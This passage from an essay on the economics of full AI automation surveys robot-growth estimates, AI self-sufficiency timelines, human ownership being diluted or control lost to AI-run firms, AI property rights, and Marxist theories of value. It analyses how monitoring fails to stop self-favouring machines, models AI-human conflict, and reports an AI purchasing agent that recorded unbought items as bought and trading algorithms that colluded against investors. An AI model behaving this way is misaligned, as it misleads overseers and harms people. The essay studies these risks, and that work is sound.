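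Binder's full calculation, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* (2026), includes construction delays, harder mining, and the cost of robots and computing. It assumes that AI can do all the work but that no other technology improves.

| | Factories run as hard as in a national emergency | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | Doubles in 1.2 years | Doubles in 9 months |
| People consume some of it | Doubles in 2.2 years | Doubles in 1.2 years |

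Robots would add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't matter much. That is a slight exaggeration, because in the full calculation such an increase raises the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years.

**Materials.** Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is scarcer, and in an economy five times today's size, miners would dig ore half as rich as today's and need about twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

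Oil would run short, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

**Construction.** Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. An economy that doubled every ten months would double twice before a two-year project was finished. Binder's estimates allow for this by treating unfinished buildings as capital that produces nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives each industry its own construction delay and finds nearly the same growth rate.

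Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would take 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second, if half of output were reinvested and new capital took six months to come into use.

Chips are a possible weak point. In the comments on Part 1, a reader argues that chipmaking is so complex that manufacturers may not be able to expand it quickly at any price. Binder replies that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but concedes that a chip shortage could go unseen in the tables because they count chips as part of a larger industry. The tables also describe American production in 2017, and the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan.

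Another objection is that machines may never do everything. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because people from the other 19 tasks could move into that one. This is much more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti's model, in which infinite productivity in 95% of tasks multiplies output by only 3.6. Binder's figure depends on people being able to switch jobs. A former accountant could learn to unload lorries fairly quickly, but learning to maintain a chip-making machine would take longer.

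History supports Jones and Tonetti on the importance of the remaining tasks. They calculate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with the same improvements in machines. Binder's calculation is good evidence that materials and building time wouldn't prevent rapid growth after full automation, but it can't show that full automation will happen because it assumes it.

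### How close machines are to reproducing themselves

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows money down the supply chain to see how much human work a product still needs. Suppose a computer maker spends 30% of its revenue on wages and 50% on parts, and the other 20% goes to its owners. If the parts maker buys nothing from anyone else and spends 40% of its revenue on wages, half the price of the computer goes to capital, with 20% going directly and 30% through the parts. If capital's share reached 100%, the machines would be reproducing themselves without paid labour.

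The Lab's July 2026 update finds no movement in that direction. Capital's share of the electronics supply chain is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is lower than it was earlier this century. However, this measure tracks payments, not how much production physically depends on workers, so a factory that spends only 1% of its revenue on wages may still have to shut down as soon as its engineers leave.

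*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that current data are little help in judging how near labour-free growth is, and that the biggest unknown is labour's share of the AI supply chain. Nobody has yet studied that share seriously.

The number of robots is growing, but slowly by these standards. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots rose 9% in 2025, a pace that would double it every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots that year. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), China installed 354,000 of them and accounted for nearly all the growth in installations. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year until 2029.

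Sales of humanoid robots are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Over 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues.

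These counts are uncertain. A Chinese industry official quoted by Liao (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* gives a first-half figure almost twice Counterpoint's. Some of those robots are working on trial factory lines.

Part 2 of Binder's series cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Production would have to double about every seven months, from around 55,000 in 2026, to reach even the lower figure. Shipments have recently grown that fast, but few of the robots do work that people would otherwise be paid to do.

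### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

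Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots are so useless. Cotra mostly blames their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, because human hands have a far better sense of touch and human bodies repair themselves and can work for decades.

Binder gives some support to Cotra. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks, so good control can make up for clumsy hands. But it doesn't solve the repair problem Lee raises. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week won't pay for itself, however clever its software is. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps once the world's machines had bigger knobs.

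Lee also expects mass production to take 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype. Six years ago, Starship's sidewalk delivery robots worked well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee thinks thin profit margins were part of the reason, so the example is weaker evidence of how fast a robot that could pay for itself in weeks would spread.

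Written instructions may not contain everything the machines need to know. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the equipment and textbooks behind. Other people might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of the lost workers knew settings and fixes that nobody had written down. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on this work, and that more intelligent systems could rediscover much of the unwritten knowledge by experimenting.

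The last few tasks that machines can't do could also keep many people employed. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby for the rest. A mine in Chile would need that person in Chile, so the total might reach tens of millions worldwide. Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough. Both suspect that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. Cotra would like someone to map the supply chain and track that number, which would measure AI's physical dependence on people in a way that wage data don't.

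Lee said that a rapid rise in humanoid production, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that Lee's own view was wrong. The 2026 figures slightly support Cotra's view, but they would be stronger evidence if more of the robots worked in factories and the makers published repair records. Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on robots, because it includes the possibility that superintelligent AI will design tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce much faster.

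### Machines that favour more machines

One reader of Binder's calculation asked who would buy a car every other day. Physical output could grow without such a buyer, because factories could use everything they made to build more factories. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether competition could push an economy into doing that by accident.

In the model, people own all the firms and the electricity supply, which is fixed. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. The machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people, and every new machine gets an exact copy of that software. Suppose each machine produces 1.5 units before it wears out. The efficient kind uses 1 unit to build its replacement and 0.5 to make consumer goods. Now suppose a copying error creates a kind that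 makes 1.01 machines and 0.49 units of consumer goods.

If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does, the market can contain the error. The price of the faulty machines falls, and if it falls far enough, firms find it unprofitable to give them much electricity and the machines stop spreading. If every machine sold for the same price, the faulty kind would spread even though everyone could identify it.

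If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty kind gets the same price and the same electricity but makes more copies of itself, so the efficient economy can't last. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines. They multiply until each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and people have nothing left to consume.

Ely and Szentes's most surprising result is that nearly perfect monitoring doesn't help. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 either way. An efficient machine never gives a reading above 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies of any machine that does. The table shows the average number of copies that survive per machine under two patterns of measurement error. A faulty kind of machine spreads if that number is above 1.

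| Copies each machine makes | Large errors are much rarer than small ones | All errors up to 0.1 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.96 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In the middle column, buyers eliminate the machines that make 5% too many copies but catch only one in 200 of those that make 1% too many, so the slightly faulty kind spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that some small fault will always get through, however accurate the measurements are. But their proof assumes that the chance of a measurement error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. In the right-hand column, the chance doesn't fall smoothly to zero, and both faulty kinds die out.

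The proof also doesn't establish how long the collapse would take. At 1.005 surviving copies per machine, the faulty kind doubles about every 140 generations, or 140 years if each machine lasted a year. If buyers recorded each machine's ancestry, they could average thousands of readings and easily detect a 1% excess.

In the model, nobody can edit the software and no government can intervene. Real developers often replace their AI systems, and each replacement could remove the accumulated errors, provided that people or trustworthy systems checked the new version. If old AI systems trained new ones without such checks, the errors could carry over, and the model would be more realistic.

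## Could AI systems that trade and own property displace human investors?

In Ely and Szentes's model, people own every company and can still end up with nothing to consume. People could also lose the companies if AI systems earned, saved and invested on their own account. How much people would lose depends on how much of the new wealth AI systems could keep. Current law doesn't let AI systems keep any, but some legal scholars want to change that.

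### Why today's owners might gain the most

It is surprisingly hard to buy results. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and he had far more money, but SpaceX is now far ahead. If AI could do the engineering, the company with more money could run more copies of the best AI engineer.

On one view, capital will matter more than ever after advanced AI arrives. A venture capital fund now lets founders keep a large stake because it needs their skill to run the company, but a fund whose AI could run start-ups would keep all the shares.

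Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives several reasons to doubt this, including that AI might change society so much that ordinary property relations become meaningless. But owners might lose out even without such an upheaval.

### How owners could lose control

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people could start out with all the capital, keep the rule of law throughout, and still lose control of the economy. Millidge compares them to the small class of landed aristocrats who held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to profit, but within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role.

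Millidge gives five reasons for the landed aristocracy's decline and thinks all of them apply to AI. One is that factories replaced farmland as the most valuable kind of capital, and owning land didn't give anyone a share in the factories. AI could similarly make compute, or something nobody has thought of yet, worth far more than today's houses and shares.

Ordinary investors can rarely buy into the fastest-growing companies while they are young, which limits how well they can protect themselves by owning a little of everything. Some of those companies hardly need investors because they can fund their growth from profits, as many early industrialists did when they borrowed enough to buy one factory or mine and used its profits to buy the next.

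Owners also can't charge each user exactly what their capital is worth to that user. Suppose a field would earn a farmer £100 a year before rent and a factory owner £1,000. A landlord who knows farming well can charge the farmer nearly £100. But if the landlord knows little about factories, or has to compete with other landlords, the factory owner may get the field for £120 and keep the other £880. An AI system that understood a new industry better than investors did could keep a surplus in the same way.

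Newcomers then reinvest what they have kept, so the original owners' share shrinks with every round of growth. Even while people remain the legal owners, they may have little control. Shareholders with stakes in hundreds of companies can't watch any of them closely, and managers know much more than they do about how each company is run. If AI systems managed the companies and worked faster than anyone could follow, people could lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

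The point about managers is the most convincing because it doesn't require any change in the law. The comparison with aristocrats is weaker because the people who overtook them were humans who could already own property. British landowners also lost money for reasons largely unrelated to Millidge's mechanisms, such as cheap imported grain. Some did very well, including the Grosvenor family, which is still among the richest in Britain because it kept its land in central London.

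Millidge thinks people could become much richer even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero, just as many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did. Millidge expects that decline to take decades or even centuries, and thinks people's political power on Earth would probably outlast their economic power.

### How fast the owners' share would shrink

Millidge argues that existing owners essentially cannot keep control of a growing economy unless they capture 100% of the gains, because if even 1% goes to others, the owners' share will eventually be diluted.

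Suppose people own the whole economy, which keeps doubling in size. In each round, a fraction *l* of the owners' gains leaks to AI systems, which reinvest everything they receive. Owners who start a round with $100 gain another $100 but lose $100 × *l* of it, so they finish with $100 × (2 − *l*). If nothing had leaked, they would have $200. Each doubling therefore multiplies the owners' share of the economy by:

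(2 − *l*)/2

| Owners' gains that leak to AI systems | Doublings until the owners' share halves | Owners' share after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 86% |
| 10% | 14 | 21% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.02% |

With a 1% leak, Millidge is right in principle, but the process is so slow that it hardly matters. After 138 doublings, the economy would have grown by a factor with 42 digits. Even the robot explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe would reach its energy limit after about 30 doublings. With a 50% leak, owners would lose most of their share within five doublings. That would take more than a century at today's growth rates, but only five years if the economy doubled every year. (They would still be about 190,000 times richer after 30 doublings than when they started.)

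Millidge thinks the share of new value that goes to existing owners is probably below 50% today, as it was in the Industrial Revolution, which would put the leak in the bottom row. But most of the rest has gone to human founders and workers. When a student starts a company and becomes a billionaire, older fortunes lose some of their share of the economy to another human, so humanity's total share doesn't fall. The model depends on the fraction of new value that AI systems keep for themselves, which can't be estimated from history.

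Millidge also sees little direct economic incentive to build independent AI agents instead of ones that follow human wishes. Independent agents might still appear because of mistakes, hostile people or a slow drift towards giving AI more autonomy. If Millidge is right about the incentives, the leak could start close to zero.

The model also assumes that none of the AI systems' gains return to people. If a fraction *m* did, through taxes or rent, people's share of the economy would settle at *m*/(*l* + *m*) instead of falling to zero. If the leak *l* were 10% and *m* were 30%, people would keep 75% of the economy however long it grew.

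### Can an AI system own anything?

AI systems are currently property. If an AI agent earns $1 million, the money belongs to the person or company that operates the agent, or to whoever has a contractual claim to the money.

Companies can own property, so an AI system might gain control of assets by running one. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But a human director who approved whatever an AI system proposed would formally meet that requirement. Other kinds of organisation need less human involvement. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. It also cites two legal scholars, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, who have argued that autonomous software could operate through existing kinds of legal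 entity.

Some American states are trying to stop AI systems from owning property. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that ban legal personhood for AI, declare that AI can't be conscious, or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood. Utah's law also denies personhood to plants and the weather, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

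Supporters of these laws want to keep humans accountable for harm and protect children, and some have religious reasons. A ban on personhood would make it hard for an AI system to hold property in its own name. But the system could still manage a company that people own, so a ban wouldn't address the loss of control that Millidge describes. Tennessee now has both a ban on AI personhood and a law that recognises organisations governed by software.

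### The case for AI property rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026) think AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people and AI systems will otherwise be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace.

Suppose peace between humans and AI systems is worth 3 to each side and open conflict is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable by letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts. The two sides could then trade for years, and an attack would destroy those future gains.

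Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5. A side that expects peace will now keep it, because peace is worth 5 to it and attacking is worth 4. But a side that expects an attack will still attack, because it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If people had nothing left that AI systems would buy or rent, the value of peace would fall back to 3.

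Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, by the same two authors, adds the economic argument that workers who can't keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent anything. It cites the economists Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%.

AI systems may not respond in the same way. Serfs had families and plans of their own, while developers train AI systems to do the work people give them. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to have some goals that their developers didn't intend. Systems with such goals might work harder if they could spend their earnings on them, but people would then be handing resources to systems whose goals they don't share.

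Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems might end up consuming half of all resources, but argue that faster growth would eventually make up for it. If AI rights raised growth from 8% to 10% a year, people would break even after about 38 years. They would have to wait longer if the AI systems' share kept rising, as it does in the dilution model. Salib and Goldstein would address the resulting inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems held them.

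In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi discusses a future in which AI does nearly all the work and people live off land and company shares. He argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems wouldn't seize those assets even if they owned most of the wealth, because each would worry about being next. Similarly, the rest of the United States could easily take Alaska's $1 trillion of wealth by force, but doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere.

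thezvi disagrees, and expects that AI systems could agree to take human property while respecting each other's. History gives some support to this. The United States took most Native American land without making settlers doubt their own deeds. The settlers could see who was losing property and knew that they weren't in that group.

### Companies that people own and AI runs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest a compromise called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, but its owners would have to be people listed on a public register.

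Every action would need a digital key. The AI manager would hold the master key and could give other AI agents more limited ones. For example, one key might let an agent spend up to $100, and another might only let an agent read files. If an agent broke into somebody's network, investigators could trace its key to the A-corp and its owners, who could lose everything they had invested in it.

An A-corp would replace human managers but not human investors, since the owners could take the assets as dividends and close the company. However, Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might choose to pay their AI managers by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. If the managers could save this pay, it would count as a leak in the dilution model. A leak of 1% of gains would hardly matter, but competition for the best AI managers could increase their share, much as competition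 for executives raises executive pay now.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up the loss of human control. They reply that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, that A-corps would be easy to tax, and that people could vote to keep them out of critical industries. Their reply is reasonable while elected governments can enforce their laws, but owners would then depend on politics to protect them.

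### Shops with AI managers

AI systems have already begun to run small businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

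Anthropic then switched to newer models, gave the AI shopkeeper better software and opened branches in New York and London. The company found that these changes largely eliminated loss-making weeks. The AI had become good at finding products and pricing them at a profit, but it was still so accommodating that mischievous staff could exploit it.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, both managed by AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the café's AI advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. The café also passed a labour inspection. Lichtenberg relies mainly on Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, and gives no profit figures for either business.

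About 25 journalists at Fortune tested another of Andon's agents by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy guns, and it wasn't fooled by a forged letter claiming senior staff had approved a request. But it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies only just arrived in time. Petersson said the agents do well with a single task but struggle with a hundred at once.

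These trials are decent evidence that AI can manage a very simple business, and newer models would probably do better. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can displace investors. Andon Labs legally employs the workers at its San Francisco shop, and the AI manager has no legal claim to the profits.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Trading looks like a more direct way for AI to take wealth from human investors, because it doesn't involve customers or staff. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied AI trading in a simulated market. (Goldstein here is the economist Itay Goldstein, not Salib's co-author Simon Goldstein.) Some traders knew what an asset was really worth, while others traded at random or ignored new information. The researchers replaced the informed traders with algorithms that learned by trial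 and error.

Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1, and they pay the final price for all of them. If each buys the number that maximizes its own profit given what the other is buying, each ends up with about 3,333 shares and a profit of $11,111. If both stopped at 2,500, each would make $12,500. But either could then cheat by buying 3,750 while the other still bought 2,500, and make $14,063.

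Human traders would usually have to talk to each other to keep such an arrangement going, but the algorithms earned more than competitive profits without communicating. In calm markets, they learned that if one of them bought too much, the others would trade aggressively and cost everyone money, so they held back.

In noisy markets, they held back because they had learned the wrong lesson. Each algorithm kept an estimate of how profitable every strategy was, and updated it roughly like this:

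New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

A high α (alpha) means that the algorithm gives recent results much more weight than older ones. Suppose α is 0.5, and a bold strategy that earns $10 on average happens to lose $50 once. The algorithm's estimate of what that strategy earns falls from $10 to −$20. If a timid strategy reliably earns $5, the algorithm switches to it and may never try the bold one again, even though the loss was just bad luck. When every algorithm switches to timid strategies in this way, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", they all make more money.

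Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes a second set of simulations, in which algorithms that could plan ahead learned to push a price above its true value and then sell to trend-following traders.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement. This is a fair point about the word, but other investors lose the same amount of money whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

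The results are harder to apply to real markets. The algorithms were simple and all used the same settings, which made it easier for them to coordinate. Goldstein argues that the findings should carry over because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, can't tell an experiment from the real thing. But the experiment still used a simplified, artificial market. Researchers can't yet use trading records to check whether the findings carry over, because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

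### Why trading can't replace production

In the example, the traders' profit comes from the people who sold them shares too cheaply, and the company produces nothing extra. Accurate prices can help investors put money into better companies, but the benefit then comes from what those companies produce. A trader who acquired every share in the economy would have nobody left to profit from by trading and would have to live off the companies' output, like any other owner.

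Trading profits also shrink as more people get the same tools. The table extends the example to larger numbers of competing traders who all know the share is worth $110.

| Informed traders | Final price | Profit for each | Profit for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $106.67 | $11,111 | $22,222 |
| 10 | $109.09 | $826 | $8,264 |
| 100 | $109.90 | $10 | $980 |

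If everyone could buy equally good trading AI, the bottom row would be the most realistic. Dou and colleagues expect that if one trader adopted a better algorithm, the others would have to match it, leaving hardly any profit. When they let the algorithms choose their own level of sophistication, the algorithms often settled on simple methods, which kept profits up for all of them. Real trading firms might find that harder to sustain, because any of them could earn more for a while by upgrading. A firm that kept its best AI to itself could stay ahead for longer.

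Goldstein expects people to remain in the market because they have information that algorithms lack. That advantage may not last if AI agents can phone suppliers and visit factories by video. But human investors don't need to outperform AI traders to stay rich. An investor who lost 1% of their wealth to better traders every year would have half as much after 69 years as they otherwise would. They would lose far less if they bought a broad mix of shares and rarely traded, and they would still receive part of whatever the companies earned.

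## Would the result still be capitalism?

Under capitalism most people live by selling their work, but in a fully automated economy nobody would have any work to sell. Companies would still compete, and owners would still trade shares and reinvest their gains, so someone who lived on dividends might think capitalism had carried on as normal.

The table shows which of the four features of capitalism each of five possible outcomes would have. It assumes that people have little paid work left in every outcome except technofeudalism, which some writers think has already begun.

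| Outcome | Private ownership | Wage labour | Markets | Reinvestment for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners with few workers | Yes | Almost none | Yes | Yes |
| Technofeudalism | Yes | Yes, so far | Weaker, because platforms set the terms | Weaker, because owners live on rent |
| Public ownership with citizen dividends | Little | Almost none | Yes | Yes, by a public fund |
| AI-assisted planning | Little | Almost none | Little | No |
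| AI owners | Yes, but the owners aren't people | None for people | Yes | Yes |

Public ownership comes in degrees. Norway's oil fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies, and Norway is still capitalist. If a public fund owned every data centre and robot factory, little private ownership would remain, even if the companies competed as before.

The case in the last row could be more capitalist than it looks. If nobody owned an AI system and a company paid it for its work, the system would be selling its labour much as people do now. An economy in which AI systems were both the owners and the employees could keep all four features without any people in it.

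### Ricardo changes his mind

The British economist David Ricardo at first thought machines would benefit everyone. He dismissed worries about them before Parliament in 1819, according to Krugman's *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026). Two years later, in a new chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo wrote that machinery is "often very injurious" to workers.

He gave the example of a capitalist who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessities, which covers the next year's wages and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year, the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessities. After taking the usual £2,000 of profit, the capitalist has £5,500 left for wages. The profit hasn't changed, but the money for wages has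 fallen by 58%.

Ricardo expected part of this loss to be temporary. Machines make goods cheaper, so owners can save more and use the savings to hire people, or they can employ more servants. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because owners would then take their capital abroad. He argued that capital spent on machines at home would at least create some jobs, since people have to build and run the machines.

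That last argument fails under full automation, as Ricardo seems to have realised. In a letter of June 1821, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist". Ricardo thus expected owners to do well without workers, whereas Karl Marx's theory implies that they would make no profits.

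### Why Marx thought profit needed workers

Marx's argument has five steps:

1. The value of a product depends on the labour needed to make it, including the labour that went into the machines and materials.
2. A machine passes on its own value as it wears out, but adds nothing more. A £1,000 loom that lasts ten years adds £100 a year to the value of the cloth.
3. Workers add more value than they receive in wages. If they earn their keep in half a day, the owner gets whatever they add in the other half. Marx called this surplus value and thought all profit came from it.
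4. The first owner to install a better machine can undercut competitors and make extra profit. The competitors then buy the same machine, and the extra profit disappears.
5. By then, all the owners have more money tied up in machines for every pound they spend on wages. Only the wages bring in surplus value, so the rate of profit falls.

If *s* is surplus value, *c* is spending on machines and materials, and *v* is spending on wages, then:

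Rate of profit = *s*/(*c* + *v*)

In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx sets both wages and surplus value at £100. The rate of profit is then 67% when machines and materials cost £50, and 20% when they cost £400. If owners replaced every worker with machines, wages and surplus value would both be zero, and so would profit.

Marx described the fall in the rate of profit as a tendency, and total profit could grow while the rate fell. In another of his examples, wages rise from £2 million to £3 million while spending on machines and materials rises from £4 million to £15 million. The rate of profit halves, from 33% to 17%, but total profit rises from £2 million to £3 million.

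The socialist column *Cooking the Books 2* explains that a single factory without workers could also stay profitable. Investors move their money to wherever it earns most, so different industries tend towards the same rate of profit. Suppose two industries have £100 of capital each. One is fully automated, while the other spends £50 on wages and gets £50 of surplus value. Competition spreads that £50 over £200 of capital, so the industries each earn £25, a 25% return. On Marx's theory, the automated industry's profit comes from the other industry's workers, and it would vanish if both industries automated.

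In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism from a Marxist, and a neoclassical, point of view*, the economist Branko Milanovic, writing as branko2f7, points out that this fits badly with the higher profits investors expect from AI.

### Profit without workers

It is easy to construct an economy that has profits but no workers. Suppose robots and steel are the only products, and each industry uses up some of both. If one robot sells for the price of two tonnes of steel, a year's accounts look like this:

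| Industry | Uses up | Produces | Cost, in tonnes of steel | Sales, in tonnes of steel | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 18 robots, 60 tonnes | 60 robots | 96 | 120 | 25% |
| Steel | 30 robots, 20 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 80 | 100 | 25% |

The owners start the year with 48 robots and 80 tonnes of steel and finish it with 60 robots and 100 tonnes. Both industries make a 25% profit without anyone working. The technology determines the price, because at any other price one industry would earn more than the other. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a general theory of this kind, which Vienneau (2024) describes as a theory of value for a fully automated economy.

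A Marxist can reply that the owners have gained robots and steel but no new *value*. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) explicitly assumes that only living labour creates value, although AI may raise output and cut costs. Surplus value must then disappear along with the workers. But the owners would still have 12 more robots, which they could live on or reinvest.

Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) defends Marx's assumption by arguing that human labour has unique causal powers, and calls the opposing view reactionary because it serves the interests of capital. But a theory's truth doesn't depend on whose interests it serves. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more persuasively that once AI can reproduce a piece of mental work with little extra human effort, the labour in that work no longer explains its price or how much good it does.

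Marx's theory therefore gives no good reason to expect profits to vanish under full automation. But his definition of capitalism requires wage labour, so people who lived off robots would be rich without being capitalists.

Some Marxists doubt that capitalism would ever get that far. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, argues that workers displaced by machines become so cheap to hire that employers have less reason to buy more machines. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reviews several authors who make similar arguments. Low wages could slow automation, but only while the machines cost more than a worker needs to live on. An unemployed barber might agree to work for $10 an hour to compete with a robot that costs $12, but couldn't live on less than $1 an hour if the robot's cost fell that low.

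### Who would buy the goods?

Another common argument holds that capitalism would destroy itself by taking away its customers' incomes. The Critic's *Will capitalism end capitalism?* concludes that if a large share of jobs disappeared, a system built on mass consumption couldn't survive without the wages that had paid for it.

The money companies stop paying in wages becomes income for someone else. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods. Workers earn $60 and spend it all, while owners earn $40, spend $20 on themselves and invest $20 in new machines. After full automation, owners earn the whole $100. If they spend $40 on themselves and $60 on machines, companies still sell everything they make.

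Owners as a group also gain nothing from customers whose only money comes from the owners. If a shopkeeper gives a passer-by $100 and the passer-by spends it in the shop, the shopkeeper ends up with the same $100 and fewer groceries.

Ricardo argued that when workers lose their wages, businesses stop making what nobody can pay for and make what people with money want instead. He didn't expect those people to run out of wants, and quoted Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits how much food a person desires, while the desire for fine houses, clothes and furniture has no certain limit. An economy could therefore stay in balance even if it stopped making bread for people who could no longer afford it.

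The demand objection is much stronger as a warning about the transition. If the owners in the example spent only $90 and kept $10 in cash, companies would have unsold goods and cut production. Owners might well spend less while sales were falling, and a factory that makes cheap cars can't quickly switch to making data centre equipment. Central banks could respond by cutting interest rates, and governments by giving people money to spend. No single company could solve the problem by keeping its staff. A supermarket with 1% of a town's trade that paid $1 million in unnecessary wages might get only $10,000 back in sales.

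### Mason and goods that are almost free to copy

In *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published, Marx also gave a different account of how capitalism might end. He argued that as industry comes to rely on science, the wealth it produces depends less on the hours people work, but capitalism still measures wealth by labour time. Eventually that measure stops making sense, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". Workers then have to take control of the surplus themselves, and everyone gets more free time.

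The automation in the Fragment is only partial. People still watch over and regulate the machines, and Marx calls their direct labour indispensable, though subordinate.

The journalist Paul Mason built on this passage in his book *Postcapitalism* (2015), and returns to it in The New World's *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*. His argument starts with information goods, such as songs, software and engine designs. Any number of people can use the same song at once, and another copy costs almost nothing. Competition should therefore push the price towards zero, unless copyright or a patent gives somebody a monopoly. Mason wants governments to pay the creators, weaken these property rights and treat the information as a public good. People could then work less and do more for each other outside the market.

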